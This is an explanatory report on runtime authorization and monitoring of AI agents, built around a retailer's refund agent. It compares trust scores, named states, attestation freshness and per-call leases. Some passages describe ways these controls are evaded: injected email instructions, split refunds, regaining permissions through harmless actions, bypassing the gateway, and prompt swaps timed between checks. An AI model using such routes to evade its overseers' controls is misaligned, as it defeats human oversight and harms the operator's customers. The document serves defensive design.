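| Refund up to $100 to the original card | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | Refuse | Ask | Allow | Allow |
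| Refund over $100 and up to $500 to the original card | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Ask | Allow |
| Refund over $500, or to another card | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Export all customer records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The agent can't perform the last two actions at any level, because the retailer never delegated them.

The $180 refund for the coffee grinder has a risk of 3. If every check passes, the agent issues it alone. If a kernel patch is pending, the agent is at level 2, and a staff member must approve the refund. If the agent has opened the courier's email, it drops to level 1, and the enforcement point blocks the refund. If someone has edited the prompt, the agent is at level 0 and can only draft replies from the customer's own message.

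Moving right in any row, toward better evidence, never takes a permission away. But the table rates one action at a time, so an agent at level 2 could issue fifty refunds of $100, a total of $5,000, without asking anyone. Sharma and Shah warn about such attacks, in which each step is permissible but the sequence is harmful. The retailer would need a separate limit on the total, such as $1,000 a day, above which every refund requires a person's approval.

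### Trust scores or named states?

Sharma and Shah object to "opaque trust scores" and want operators to be able to understand and audit an agent's status. They propose that an agent be in one of a few named states, such as normal, restricted, quarantined or reviewed. Specific events would move it between these states, including repeated refusals, suspicious patterns of tool use, failed integrity checks and data of an unexpected classification.

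For the support agent, "normal" could correspond to level 3, "restricted" to levels 1 and 2, and "quarantined" to level 0. "Reviewed" fits less easily because it seems to describe how an agent left quarantine rather than what it is now allowed to do.

Named states have the strongest advantage over scores when something goes wrong. An employee who sees "restricted: opened an email from an unknown sender" knows why the refund tool has disappeared and whether that makes sense, while one who sees only a score drop from 0.66 to 0.64 would have to work through the calculation to find out. An attacker who can influence several small inputs may also be able to keep a score just above its threshold, which is harder if a single failed check changes the state.

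Scores have an advantage over rules when no single event is conclusive. For example, three slightly unusual refunds, a slightly unusual tone and a new delivery address may together justify a closer look, but writing a rule for every such combination would be impractical. Scores can also reflect gradual change, as AgentCap's record of past conduct does.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Shi and colleagues turn their ratio into three responses, and AgentCap removes capabilities at set thresholds, so both end up with a few states. Sharma and Shah's named states can also depend on a score, because their triggers use words like "repeated" and "suspicious", which somebody has to define with a number or a classifier. They concede that some of these judgments may come from probabilistic classifiers, and they promise predictable enforcement only after the classifier has given its answer.

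The main disagreement is over whether a good score may outweigh a failed check. For the support agent it shouldn't, for the same reason that a good host can't make up for an altered prompt. The retailer can use scores to lower the agent's level or flag a session for review, and raise the level only when specific conditions are met. Neither paper offers experimental evidence that operators make better decisions with one approach than with the other.

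### Withholding keys and credentials

An enforcement point can refuse only the calls that reach it. Sharma and Shah note that an agent with another route to its tools or the network may bypass the checks. The retailer can guard against this by withholding something the action requires. For example, if a key store releases the payment credential only once the agent reaches level 2, a level 0 agent that bypasses the gateway still has no credential to present to the payment service.

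Weight Custody Manifests (WCM) apply this method to the model itself. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published on September 23, 2026, describes a company that wants to run an agent over sensitive records on its own machines. The model's provider is willing to supply the weights, but only for use by a serving program that it has approved. WCM is an open specification, not yet at version 1.0, for meeting both demands. The weights arrive encrypted, and a service called a key broker decides whether to release the key:

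1. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key broker, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software.
2. The serving program asks for the key, and the broker sends it a nonce.
3. The program's TEE returns signed evidence that includes the nonce and a temporary public key. The policy can require evidence from the graphics processor too.
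4. The broker checks the evidence against the manifest and confirms that nobody has revoked the approval.
5. The broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that only the program that supplied the evidence can read it.

The last step stops an attacker from obtaining the key by forwarding another machine's genuine evidence. The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves malicious software, sign it with his own keys and submit it with the request.

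In the foundation's demonstration, the broker released the key for a request with the approved measurement and refused it for one with a changed measurement, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. The demonstration tested only the policy logic, because it used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no real weights or hardware enclave. The reference software also passed 91 conformance checks, which the foundation describes as a self-test, not an independent certification. The checks don't cover cryptographic verification of graphics processors, where a large model would normally run.

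Withholding a key works best before its release, because nobody can take back a key once a program has copied it. WCM therefore requires the serving program to renew its authorization at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the program must stop serving the model and erase the key. The foundation cautions that a status change in the software doesn't prove the key is gone from the machine's memory. An approved program can also contain a function that exports the weights.

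A model key gives full access or none, but the retailer could release a different credential at each permission level. The level 1 credential would open order records without addresses, and the level 2 credential would allow full records and refunds. The $500 and $100 limits would still need a gateway or a payment service to enforce them, since a credential that can refund $100 can usually also refund $400. Keeping the payment credential in the gateway is safer, because the agent never receives it and so can't leak it.

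### Automatic approval inside a sandbox

Coding agents use a simpler mapping that depends mainly on whether a sandbox confines the agent's commands. These agents run commands on a developer's computer, and approving each one soon causes consent fatigue. Since 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have offered settings that let commands run without approval inside a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox, typically by restricting which files the commands can change and which network addresses they can reach.

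When an agent runs a project's tests, the command only needs to write to the project folder and doesn't need the network, so it runs immediately. If the agent then tries to publish the code, the command has to leave the sandbox, so the developer must approve it. In the risk formula, the sandbox reduces the scope of whatever the command does, which makes approval less necessary. This doesn't require the agent to be trustworthy or anyone to predict what the command will do.

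The requirements are the same as for the refund system. The program that starts the command, not the model, has to establish that the sandbox is active. If the sandbox fails to start, the program should ask the developer or refuse, because running the command anyway would treat missing evidence as a successful verification.

A sandbox also leaves some risks unchanged. A command confined to the project folder can still delete a week's unsaved work, an action that rates low for scope but high for irreversibility. If the folder contains a password and the sandbox permits connections to a public code-hosting site, the command may be able to upload the password to an attacker's account there. A developer who relies on automatic approval should therefore keep backups outside the folder, keep passwords out of it, and permit as few addresses as the work allows.

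## When should an agent gain or lose a permission level?

The retailer's permission table gives the support agent a level for one set of readings, but readings arrive all day and many fluctuate. Suppose a level requires a score of 0.65 and the agent's last six scores are 0.66, 0.64, 0.66, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.64. If the retailer recomputes the level at every reading, the level changes five times, although nothing important about the agent has changed. The agent may promise a customer a refund just before it loses access to the refund tool.

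Flicker also helps attackers. Suppose an agent should be at the lower level, but noise gives each reading a 10% chance of being high. If the readings are independent, the agent has an 88% chance of at least one high reading in 20, and one is enough to let it issue a refund. If the rule requires three high readings in a row, the chance over the same 20 readings falls below 2%.

### Why authority rises slowly and falls fast

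Most designs raise an agent's permission level slowly and cut it at once, because waiting for confirmation makes sense before a rise but is dangerous before a cut. With one reading a minute, a rule that waits for three bad readings gives a hijacked agent two extra minutes to pay out money. If the retailer cuts the level wrongly, staff approve some refunds by hand for a while, whereas if it raises the level wrongly, it may lose money that it can't recover. Shi and colleagues trace security violations to agents that keep high privileges while the grounds for trusting them deteriorate.

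An immediate cut can do damage of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents at a bank or similar company, give the example of a trading agent. If someone stops it halfway through a set of trades, it may leave the company exposed to a loss that the remaining trades would have offset. They propose four degrees of containment:

- closer monitoring, with human checks on high-risk decisions
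- letting the agent finish its current task but not plan a new one
- removing some tools or replacing them with read-only versions
- moving the agent to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but harmless responses

Letting an agent finish its task is risky if an attacker chose the task. If the support agent loses its refund tool after paying a customer but before recording the payment, the gateway could record it instead, so that nobody pays the customer twice.

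Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, with language models generating the agents' logs and judging the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts while they were under way. The tests didn't measure whether gradual containment does less damage than stopping the agent.

Counting readings is useful only for evidence that fluctuates. A prompt's hash either matches or doesn't, so a single mismatch justifies lowering the agent's permission level, and three matches in a row are no more convincing than one. Before restoring the level, the retailer needs to know why the check failed. If the verifier was unreachable, a new match is enough. If someone edited the prompt without approval and then restored it, the hash will match again, but the intruder may still have access.

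### The TRAP rule

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify and test a rule of this kind, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). It starts from a readiness score

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

where T is trust in the agent, S is the stability of its operation and R is the risk of its current context, each between 0 and 1. Five band edges, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The level a score warrants is the number of edges it reaches, so 0.40 warrants level 2. But the agent doesn't automatically get that level. At each reading, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

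1. If g has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous reading, the agent drops at once to the level that g now warrants, unless its level is already lower.
2. If g is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the agent's current level, the reading counts toward a rise. After three such readings in a row, the agent rises by one level and the count starts again.
3. In all other cases, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

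For example, an agent at level 2 needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.55 to reach level 3. If it scores 0.56, 0.57, 0.54, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.57, the third score resets the count, and the agent reaches level 3 at the sixth. If its next score is 0.30, it drops straight to level 1.

With these settings, no agent can rise to level 5, because that requires a score of 0.85 and perfect trust and stability with no risk give only 0.80. An agent could hold level 5 only by starting with a perfect score.

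Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 simulated traces, each a series of 100 readings of trust, stability and risk. Conditions suddenly worsen at reading 40 and start to recover at reading 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which waits for three readings before raising or lowering the permission level, and with versions of TRAP that use only trust or only risk.

| Rule | Readings before the first cut | Readings before the first rise in recovery | Share of rises granted while conditions were bad |
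|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0 | 10.72 | 0% |
| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 0% |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.13 | 1% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.28 | 24% |

TRAP cut the agent's authority as soon as conditions worsened, while the symmetric rule waited for its third bad reading. The risk-only rule recovered fastest, but it also gave agents more authority in the middle of the bad period. The simulation draws each risk value independently of the last, so three low values in a row can look like a recovery.

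TRAP's faster recovery overstates its advantage, because recovery is measured as the time to the *first* rise in level, and TRAP often starts from a lower level. Suppose the readiness score falls to 0.18 and stays there. TRAP cuts its agent to level 0, and the agent can rise again once the score reaches 0.25. The symmetric rule stops at level 1, because a further fall requires scores below 0.15, and the next rise from there requires 0.40. TRAP's earlier rise therefore only returns its agent to level 1, which the agent under the symmetric rule never lost. This probably explains why TRAP was earlier on 34 of the 99 traces that allow a comparison and tied on the other 65.

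TRAP also has no separate requirement for trust, so good stability can make up for low trust. On average, 55.5% of its rises during recovery happened while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

An operator can make TRAP more cautious. In a simulation, requiring four high readings instead of two delayed the first rise in level from 9.48 readings to 11.74, and increasing the margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed it from 9.18 to 12.57. The simulation can't show which settings are best, because it involved no language model and its levels granted no actual permissions.

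### A decline too gradual to trigger a cut

TRAP lowers a permission level only after a sharp drop in readiness, so it misses a steady decline. In the following sequence, readiness falls by 0.09 at each reading, just under the 0.10 drop that triggers a cut. The last column adds a second trigger, explained below.

| Reading | Readiness | Level warranted | Level under TRAP | Level with a second trigger |
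|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The agent keeps level 3 when its readiness warrants only level 1. It would keep level 3 even if readiness continued falling to the minimum, as long as it fell by no more than 0.10 per step. If the fall from 0.535 to 0.265 had happened in one step, TRAP would have cut the agent to level 1 immediately.

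Shihab and colleagues measured this weakness in another experiment. They spread the decline in the same 100 traces over 5, 10 or 20 readings, then counted the readings, out of 20 in the bad period, at which the agent had more authority than its readiness warranted.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 readings | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
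| 10 readings | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 readings | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP was by far the best rule for a sudden decline, but for the two slowest declines it did slightly worse than never changing the level. The figures in the last row are lower only because readiness takes longer to fall below the level the agent holds. During the gradual declines, TRAP kept the level steady at more than 99% of readings, so a retailer that watched only how often the level changed would have seen excellent stability and missed the problem.

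Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, keeping the immediate cut after a sharp drop and adding a trigger based on the score itself. One version would cut the agent to the level its score warrants whenever the score is more than 0.05 below the lower edge of its current level. Level 3 starts at 0.50, so the score of 0.445 at the second reading triggers a cut to level 2. The score of 0.355 is still within level 2, and 0.265 triggers a cut to level 1. The 0.05 margin prevents cuts for small dips, but it also lets an agent with a score of 0.46 hold level 3 indefinitely. If the retailer thinks that is too generous, it can also cut the level after three consecutive readings below the edge, however small the gap.

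An agent's level depends on its past as well as its present condition. Shihab and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which TRAP left one agent at level 0 and another at level 3 with the same readiness score, 0.536. If both stayed at that score, the first agent would rise to level 2 after six readings and stop there, because level 3 requires 0.55, while the second would stay at level 3. Any rule that waits before raising authority needs some memory. But staff who see two agents at different levels can't conclude that the agents are in different conditions, so the display should also show the current score.

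### AgentCap's trust score

TRAP takes trust as an input and leaves its calculation to someone else. *AgentCap* calculates trust from the agent's conduct. The score t starts at 0.8 and changes after each outcome:

after a normal outcome, t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

after an anomalous outcome, t′ = t(1 − 0.3)

A normal outcome raises the score by only 1% of the gap between it and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower a score of 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses the right to change data after the second anomaly and is put in a sandbox with no permissions after the third.

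Recovery takes much longer. After n normal outcomes, an agent that starts at 0.392 has a score of

1 − 0.608 × 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 0.8 when n is 111. So two anomalies take more than a hundred normal outcomes to undo.

The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, which is also the starting score. A new agent that has one anomaly therefore can't send money again until it has had 79 normal outcomes. Even an agent with a long record and a perfect score of 1.0 drops to 0.7 after one anomaly and needs 41 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

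This is harsh because AgentCap counts its own refusals as anomalies. The intention is to notice an agent that is probing for a gap in the policy. But the gate also refuses a call if the agent has skipped a required step, such as checking the balance before a payment, and the score treats carelessness and probing alike. If a fraction p of the agent's calls are anomalous, its average score settles at

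0.01(1 − p) / (0.01 + 0.29p)

The average is 0.8 when one call in 121 is anomalous. It falls to 0.62 when one call in 50 is anomalous, so a support agent that makes only occasional mistakes would be unable to issue refunds most of the time.

An attacker could use the same rule to shut down the support desk by sending three emails in quick succession, each with a hidden instruction to make a forbidden payment. If the agent obeys, the gate blocks the payments, but the agent ends up in the sandbox. Its score covers all its sessions, so other customers lose service too. The sandboxed agent has no permissions and can't regain them through normal calls, so someone has to readmit it. The retailer could limit the damage by cutting permissions only in the session that read the emails, and cutting them everywhere only if the same fault appears in several unrelated sessions.

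A patient attacker who controls a retailer's agent can use harmless actions to regain a lost permission. If looking up an order counts as much as issuing a refund, 79 lookups will restore the agent's right to send money after an anomaly. The retailer should therefore keep separate records for different types of action. Lookups could earn access to more lookups, but only undisputed refunds would count toward permission to issue larger ones.

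AgentCap's tests don't show how often honest agents lose authority. Across 23 settings, it took between 1 and 10 anomalies to sandbox an agent, depending mainly on the decay rate. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which always went through, but that is too few to estimate how often agents are wrongly restricted. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks from 33.2% to zero. That result comes from the whole system, including its checks on each call's arguments, so it is little evidence for the trust score.

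### AWS's four tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that companies can build with Amazon's cloud services. The design scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
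| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; anomalies go to review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, it must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. To reach T3, for example, its score must stay at 76 or higher. A T3 agent falls back to T2 as soon as its score drops below 71. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents an agent near the boundary from repeatedly switching tiers. Demotion is also immediate if the safety score falls below a separate floor or the system detects an injected instruction.

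Without the separate minimum for safety, an agent with a safety score of 0 could still score 80 overall and stay in T3. AWS sets no minimum for accuracy. An agent that got every task wrong but was otherwise perfect would score 75, which is too low to earn T3 but high enough to keep it. A retailer would want an accuracy minimum too, because refunding the wrong customers is expensive even if the agent breaks no rules.

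AWS offers the pattern as a template and reports no measurements of how it performs. Fifty actions is also a short record, since the true error rate could still plausibly be almost 6% even if all 50 were correct. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 correct actions in a row. This evidence therefore seems far too weak to justify T4's full access, at least for an agent that can move money.

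Relying on even a long record means assuming that the agent will keep behaving as before. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) simulates an agent that becomes unreliable at step 80. The accuracy of its answers falls from about 90% to 30%, but it remains agreeable and its conduct still looks right 93% of the time. A gate that monitors only conduct never revokes the agent's high-risk permission, but one that also tracks accuracy does. These percentages are assumptions built into the simulation, so it illustrates the danger without showing how common it is.

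Both AWS's design and AgentCap also depend on whoever reports the outcomes. In AWS's design, operators' rejections cap the agent's safety score, so if they reject 30% of its proposals, the score can't exceed 70. An operator can therefore demote a reliable agent by rejecting good proposals, or hide an unreliable one by approving everything. AgentCap treats its outcome labels as trusted configuration, so a false label changes the score just as a true one does. The retailer should be especially wary of reports from people who benefit from them. A customer whose fraudulent claim was refused has a reason to complain about the agent, and three such complaints shouldn't be enough to sandbox it. The payment provider's list of disputed refunds would be a better source, although disputes can take weeks to arrive.

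### When the configuration changes

When the retailer replaces the prompt or the model, it has to decide how much of the agent's record still counts.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test report can be genuine, signed and recent, and still not apply to an agent whose model has changed since the test. His design counts evidence only if it is valid and applies to the agent's current state. It also records what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers a review of only the affected evidence. New or restored evidence can bring authority back, up to a ceiling that the agent's principal has set. Shajari tested the design only with a trading agent and a simulated broker, and he presents the tests as evidence that the implementation works in that domain.

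AWS's pattern retests the agent after any change to its prompt, configuration or tools. The tests include hidden instructions and requests to leak data, and a single unauthorized tool call blocks the release. But the pattern stores the trust score per agent, so a new prompt that passes the tests starts at the tier the old prompt earned unless the operator resets the score. After 25 actions, half the actions in the window are still ones taken under the old prompt.

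The retailer can combine the two kinds of evidence by taking the lower of two levels:

level = min(level that the verified state allows, level that the applicable record supports)

Neither the hashes nor the track record can make up for a weakness in the other, so a new configuration can't gain the authority of an experienced one just because its hashes all match. To know which record applies, the retailer has to store each outcome with the hashes of the prompt, tools and other parts in use at the time.

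A strict version would start every new configuration with an empty record. That would be unworkable for the support desk, which edits its prompt weekly. If the agent handles 40 refunds a week and needs 50 good ones to rise, it will never get there. The retailer should instead ask whether the change could affect the behavior that the record describes. Using the four levels of its permission table, it might adopt these rules:

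| Change | What still applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approved kernel patch | Nearly all of the record, since the patch shouldn't affect decisions | Same level once attestation succeeds |
| New date for a sale in the prompt | Most of it | Same level after a replay of past tickets |
| New returns policy in the prompt | The record for replies, but not for refunds | Staff approve the first 50 refunds |
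| New tool | The record for tasks that can't involve the tool | Level 1 for other tasks until tests of the tools together |
| New model | Very little | Level 1 until it has its own record |
| Any unapproved change | Nothing | Level 0 |

In a replay, the retailer runs the old and new configurations on past tickets, with the payment tool disconnected, and has staff examine every case where the two configurations decide differently. If the new configuration makes no harmful decisions on 300 tickets, its true rate of harmful decisions on similar tickets is probably below 1%. The replay doesn't test how the new configuration would respond to an attack that none of those tickets contained, so the daily limit on total refunds should stay in place.

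Because the retailer can't measure a model behind a commercial API, a record that seems to describe one configuration may cover two. If the agent's answers to the daily test questions suddenly change, the retailer should treat the model as new until the provider explains the change.

The retailer should carry anomalies over to the next configuration by default and remove them only when someone has found the cause and confirmed that the change fixes it. Otherwise, a developer could erase a series of disputed refunds by adding a space to the prompt, which changes the hash. Good outcomes should carry over only after a review. If the retailer later restores an old prompt, the agent can regain the record it earned with that prompt, provided that the model and tools are also the same as before and the retailer hadn't replaced the prompt because of a problem with it.

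## What if the agent or its host changes after the check?

Suppose the verifier appraises the support agent at 9:00 and finds no problems. At 9:04 someone edits the prompt, and at 9:05 the agent requests a refund. If the refund system relies on the 9:00 result, it pays a refund that its rules don't allow. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which a program relies on a check after the thing it checked has changed. Orders and web pages can also change after an agent reads them, but this section covers changes to the agent or its host.

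### The exposure window

The exposure window is the longest time that can pass between a measurement and an action that relies on it. It has three parts:

window = age of the evidence + lifetime of the credential + withdrawal delay

After an agent or its host changes, the agent may keep its old permissions for a window made up of three periods. These are the maximum age of the measurements when an issuer grants a credential based on them, the credential's lifetime, and the withdrawal delay. The withdrawal delay is how long an enforcement point keeps accepting a credential after it should have stopped, for example because a gateway has stored an earlier approval. If the retailer accepts evidence that is 5 minutes old, issues one-hour tokens and lets its gateways reuse an approval for 2 minutes, the window is 67 minutes. If the issuer cancels a token early, the window includes the time until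 cancellation instead of the token's full lifetime.

If changes happen at random with an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a window W is

1 − e^(−λW)

A busy retailer might make ten changes a day to its prompt, tools, containers and host settings.

| Window | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 5 minutes | 3.4% |
| 1 minute | 0.7% |
| 5 seconds | 0.06% |

These figures are for an action at the end of the window. A refund at a random moment during the hour has about an 18% chance of coming after a change. The formula assumes that changes are equally likely at any time of day. If staff make all ten during an eight-hour working day, the chance of at least one change in a one-hour window during those eight hours rises to 71%. Most of these changes will be harmless, but a refund system that relies on the old result has no way to distinguish them from the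 harmful ones.

The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses when to make the change. The attacker can wait for the agent to pass the check and then run a script that replaces the prompt in a few milliseconds, so any window longer than that is enough. Shortening the window still limits the damage. If a hijacked agent can issue a $500 refund every two seconds and no other limit applies, the attacker can take $900,000 in an hour but at most $1,500 in five seconds.

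### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

A verifier can limit the age of evidence only if it can tell how old the evidence is. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, describes three ways to determine this.

With timestamps, the host signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. Both clocks have to be trustworthy and roughly synchronized. Many TEEs have no clock of their own, so they would have to take the time from the host they are supposed to be protected from.

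A nonce, the random number that a verifier sends with its request, avoids the need for a shared clock. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common choice in current attestation technology. They add a round trip, and the verifier has to store each one until the answer arrives.

A nonce shows that the host signed the evidence recently, but not that it took the measurements recently. Suppose the verifier finishes its appraisal 2 seconds after sending a nonce, but the host hashed the prompt 40 seconds before signing. Judged by the nonce alone, the evidence looks 2 seconds old. If the host also reports the 40-second gap and the verifier trusts that report, the verifier can treat the hash as up to 42 seconds old. If its limit is 30 seconds, it should reject the evidence.

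The last method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor broadcasts a new identifier at intervals, say every ten seconds, and each host includes the latest one in its evidence. This suits a company with thousands of agents, because they can all use the same identifier and the verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each. Messages don't reach everyone at the same moment, so the verifier may have to accept the previous identifier too, and evidence could then be almost 20 seconds old. An attacker who can delay identifiers to the verifier can make evidence from before a break-in look current. Signatures prevent forged identifiers. Numbering reveals lost or reordered ones, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that this doesn't stop a delay.

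The refund system also has to check the age of a result when it pays the refund. If it checks only when the agent connects, and the connection stays open all afternoon, it may be relying on a result that is hours old. Even a check at the moment of payment leaves a small gap, because the state can always change immediately after the host produces the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this and say the goal is merely to make the evidence recent enough for the party relying on it.

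### Changes that someone reverses before the next check

If the retailer checks the prompt's hash every hour, an intruder could replace the prompt at 9:10 and restore the approved text at 9:50. The checks at 9:00 and 10:00 would both pass, although the agent ran with the intruder's instructions for 40 minutes.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) examines this attack on small embedded devices, such as sensors that measure energy use. Malware could falsify a sensor's readings and erase itself just before the scheduled check. An unpredictable schedule wouldn't help, because the request for a check arrives over the network, and malware can erase itself when it detects the request.

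Security against this attack can be defined as a game between a verifier and an attacker. The verifier picks a starting time, after which the attacker controls all the software on the device. The attacker wins if the device's answer to a later challenge passes even though its program memory differed from the approved contents at some point since the start. Ordinary attestation does not meet this definition because it covers only the moment of measurement.

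Measuring more often takes a lot of processor time. In one example, malware needs a million processor cycles to enter, do its work and leave, while measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. To leave no gap long enough for the malware, the device would have to spend more than 78% of its time measuring itself.

RATA uses a small circuit to monitor writes to program memory and store the time of the latest one where software can't alter it. The signed measurement includes this time, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last update it authorized. Malware can't erase itself unnoticed, because the erasure is also a write.

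A second version needs no clock on the device. After a change, the circuit stores the next challenge that the verifier sends. Suppose it holds challenge 17, from just after the last authorized update. If malware is installed and then removed before the next check, the circuit stores challenge 18 at that check, and the verifier learns that something changed between the two challenges. The device has to authenticate these challenges, because otherwise malware could send it challenge 17 again and restore the old record.

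The circuit adds less than 5% to the chip's logic and makes most checks faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed can sign the short record instead of hashing everything. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that checking 8 kilobytes takes about 50 milliseconds, compared with a second for the earlier design that RATA extends.

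RATA covers only program memory, on chips much simpler than the servers that run agents. But the retailer can apply the same idea by storing its prompt in a database that raises a version number at every write. If someone changed the prompt after 9:00 and restored it before 10:00, the number would rise from 41 to 43, even though the text was the same at both times. The retailer would discover the change only after the refunds had gone through, but it would know which hour's refunds to investigate.

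### A lease for each tool call

A lease is a short-lived permission bound to a particular holder, action and verified state. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lease for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, including tools on other companies' servers. Its verifier examines the tool server instead of the agent. For example, the support agent may have a valid OAuth token for the payment provider's refund server, but the token doesn't establish what is running there. After the agent logs in, the provider might return the server to an older version with a known flaw or route requests through an undeclared proxy.

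The system may therefore run a protected call only if three conditions hold together:

valid OAuth token AND recent, acceptable appraisal of the server AND call within the lease's limits

For the coffee grinder, a lease might look like this.

| Part of the lease | Example |
|---|---|
| Holder | The support agent's key, so a copied lease is useless without it |
| Server | The particular refund server that the verifier appraised |
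| Action | One refund on order 4471, up to $180 |
| Onward connections | The card network only |
| Appraisal | A hash of the result, and the greatest age accepted |
| Policies | Version numbers of the retailer's and the provider's rules |
| Duration | Five seconds, one use |
| Receipt | The server must return a record of what it did |

The retailer's policy sets the limits on the call, and the provider's policy defines which server states are acceptable. The lease issuer grants only what both policies allow, and refuses if they conflict.

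A gate in front of the tool enforces the lease. The provider controls the gate but keeps it separate from the server program, which may be compromised. The gate makes its checks in this order:

1. The OAuth token is valid for this server.
2. The lease has a valid signature, hasn't expired and names the right policy versions.
3. The caller has the key named in the lease.
4. The appraisal covers the server named in the lease and is recent enough.
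5. The call doesn't reuse the lease in a way its rules forbid.
6. The tool, order, amount and onward connections are within the limits.

The tool runs only after these checks pass. If the lease requires a receipt, the gate checks that the receipt matches the call and its result. It then marks a single-use lease as used. This seems too late, because if two copies of the same request arrive together, both could pass the fifth check before the gate marks the lease, and the customer would get two refunds. A safer gate would mark the lease as used before running the tool.

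The amount of checking depends on risk. A low-risk call, such as looking up an order, can use OAuth alone if both policies allow it. A medium-risk call needs a narrow lease and an appraisal, which the system may reuse for a limited time. A high-risk call needs a more recent appraisal and a lease that is shorter or valid for only one use, and the policy may also require a receipt. If the system is unsure how risky a call is, it can only move the call to a higher risk class.

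Ding and colleagues compared five modes on four ordinary tasks and six kinds of misuse, repeating each ten times. The latency in the table is the time within which 95% of the ordinary requests finished.

| Mode | What it checks | Kinds of misuse blocked | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | The token | 0 of 6 | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation at connection | Also the server's state, once | 0 of 6 | 17.30 ms |
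| Stateful least privilege | The limits on the call and the order of calls | 5 of 6 | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived lease without attestation | 4 of 6 | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | Everything described above | 6 of 6 | 15.34 ms |

Every mode completed all the ordinary tasks. The full design's latency was 3 milliseconds (25.7%) higher than that of OAuth alone, but the difference may be mostly noise because each latency figure depends on the slowest two or three of only 40 requests. Two modes with extra checks were even faster than OAuth alone, and attestation at connection was slower than the full design.

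The comparison is also weaker evidence for attestation than it appears. The six kinds of misuse were calling the wrong tool, reversing two steps, inserting a step, reusing authority from an earlier step, repeating or downgrading a call, and altering a request while it streams. Most of these involve the call rather than the server, so attesting the server at connection had little chance of stopping them. The stateful mode blocked five of the six without any attestation.

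Ding and colleagues ran a separate test that addresses changes to the server more directly. They removed one part of the design at a time and repeated 190 attack attempts. The full design blocked all 190. Without the freshness check, 20 attacks succeeded by exploiting an old appraisal. Without attestation and the link to a particular server, 30 succeeded, using compromised, substituted or mismatched servers.

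They then varied the freshness window, the greatest age at which the gate accepts an appraisal.

| Freshness window | Modelled TOCTOU attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 100% |
| 500 ms | 60% |
| 5,000 ms | 0% |

These percentages depend on the timing of the modelled attacks. In a related test, Ding and colleagues inserted a 350-millisecond delay before the call, so a 200-millisecond limit was bound to catch it. An attacker who changed the server and made the call within 50 milliseconds would probably have got past the strictest setting too. The sweep shows that a window has to be shorter than the attack, but not how fast real attacks are.

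The main tests also simulated attestation, OAuth, and proof that the caller had the right key. Real attestation can take longer than the strictest window. The enclave that Jin and colleagues used needed 98 milliseconds just to produce an attestation document. In separate trials, Ding and colleagues connected their design to a real login server and a virtual TPM. Those trials showed the parts work together but didn't measure production performance or tie every fact about the server to hardware.

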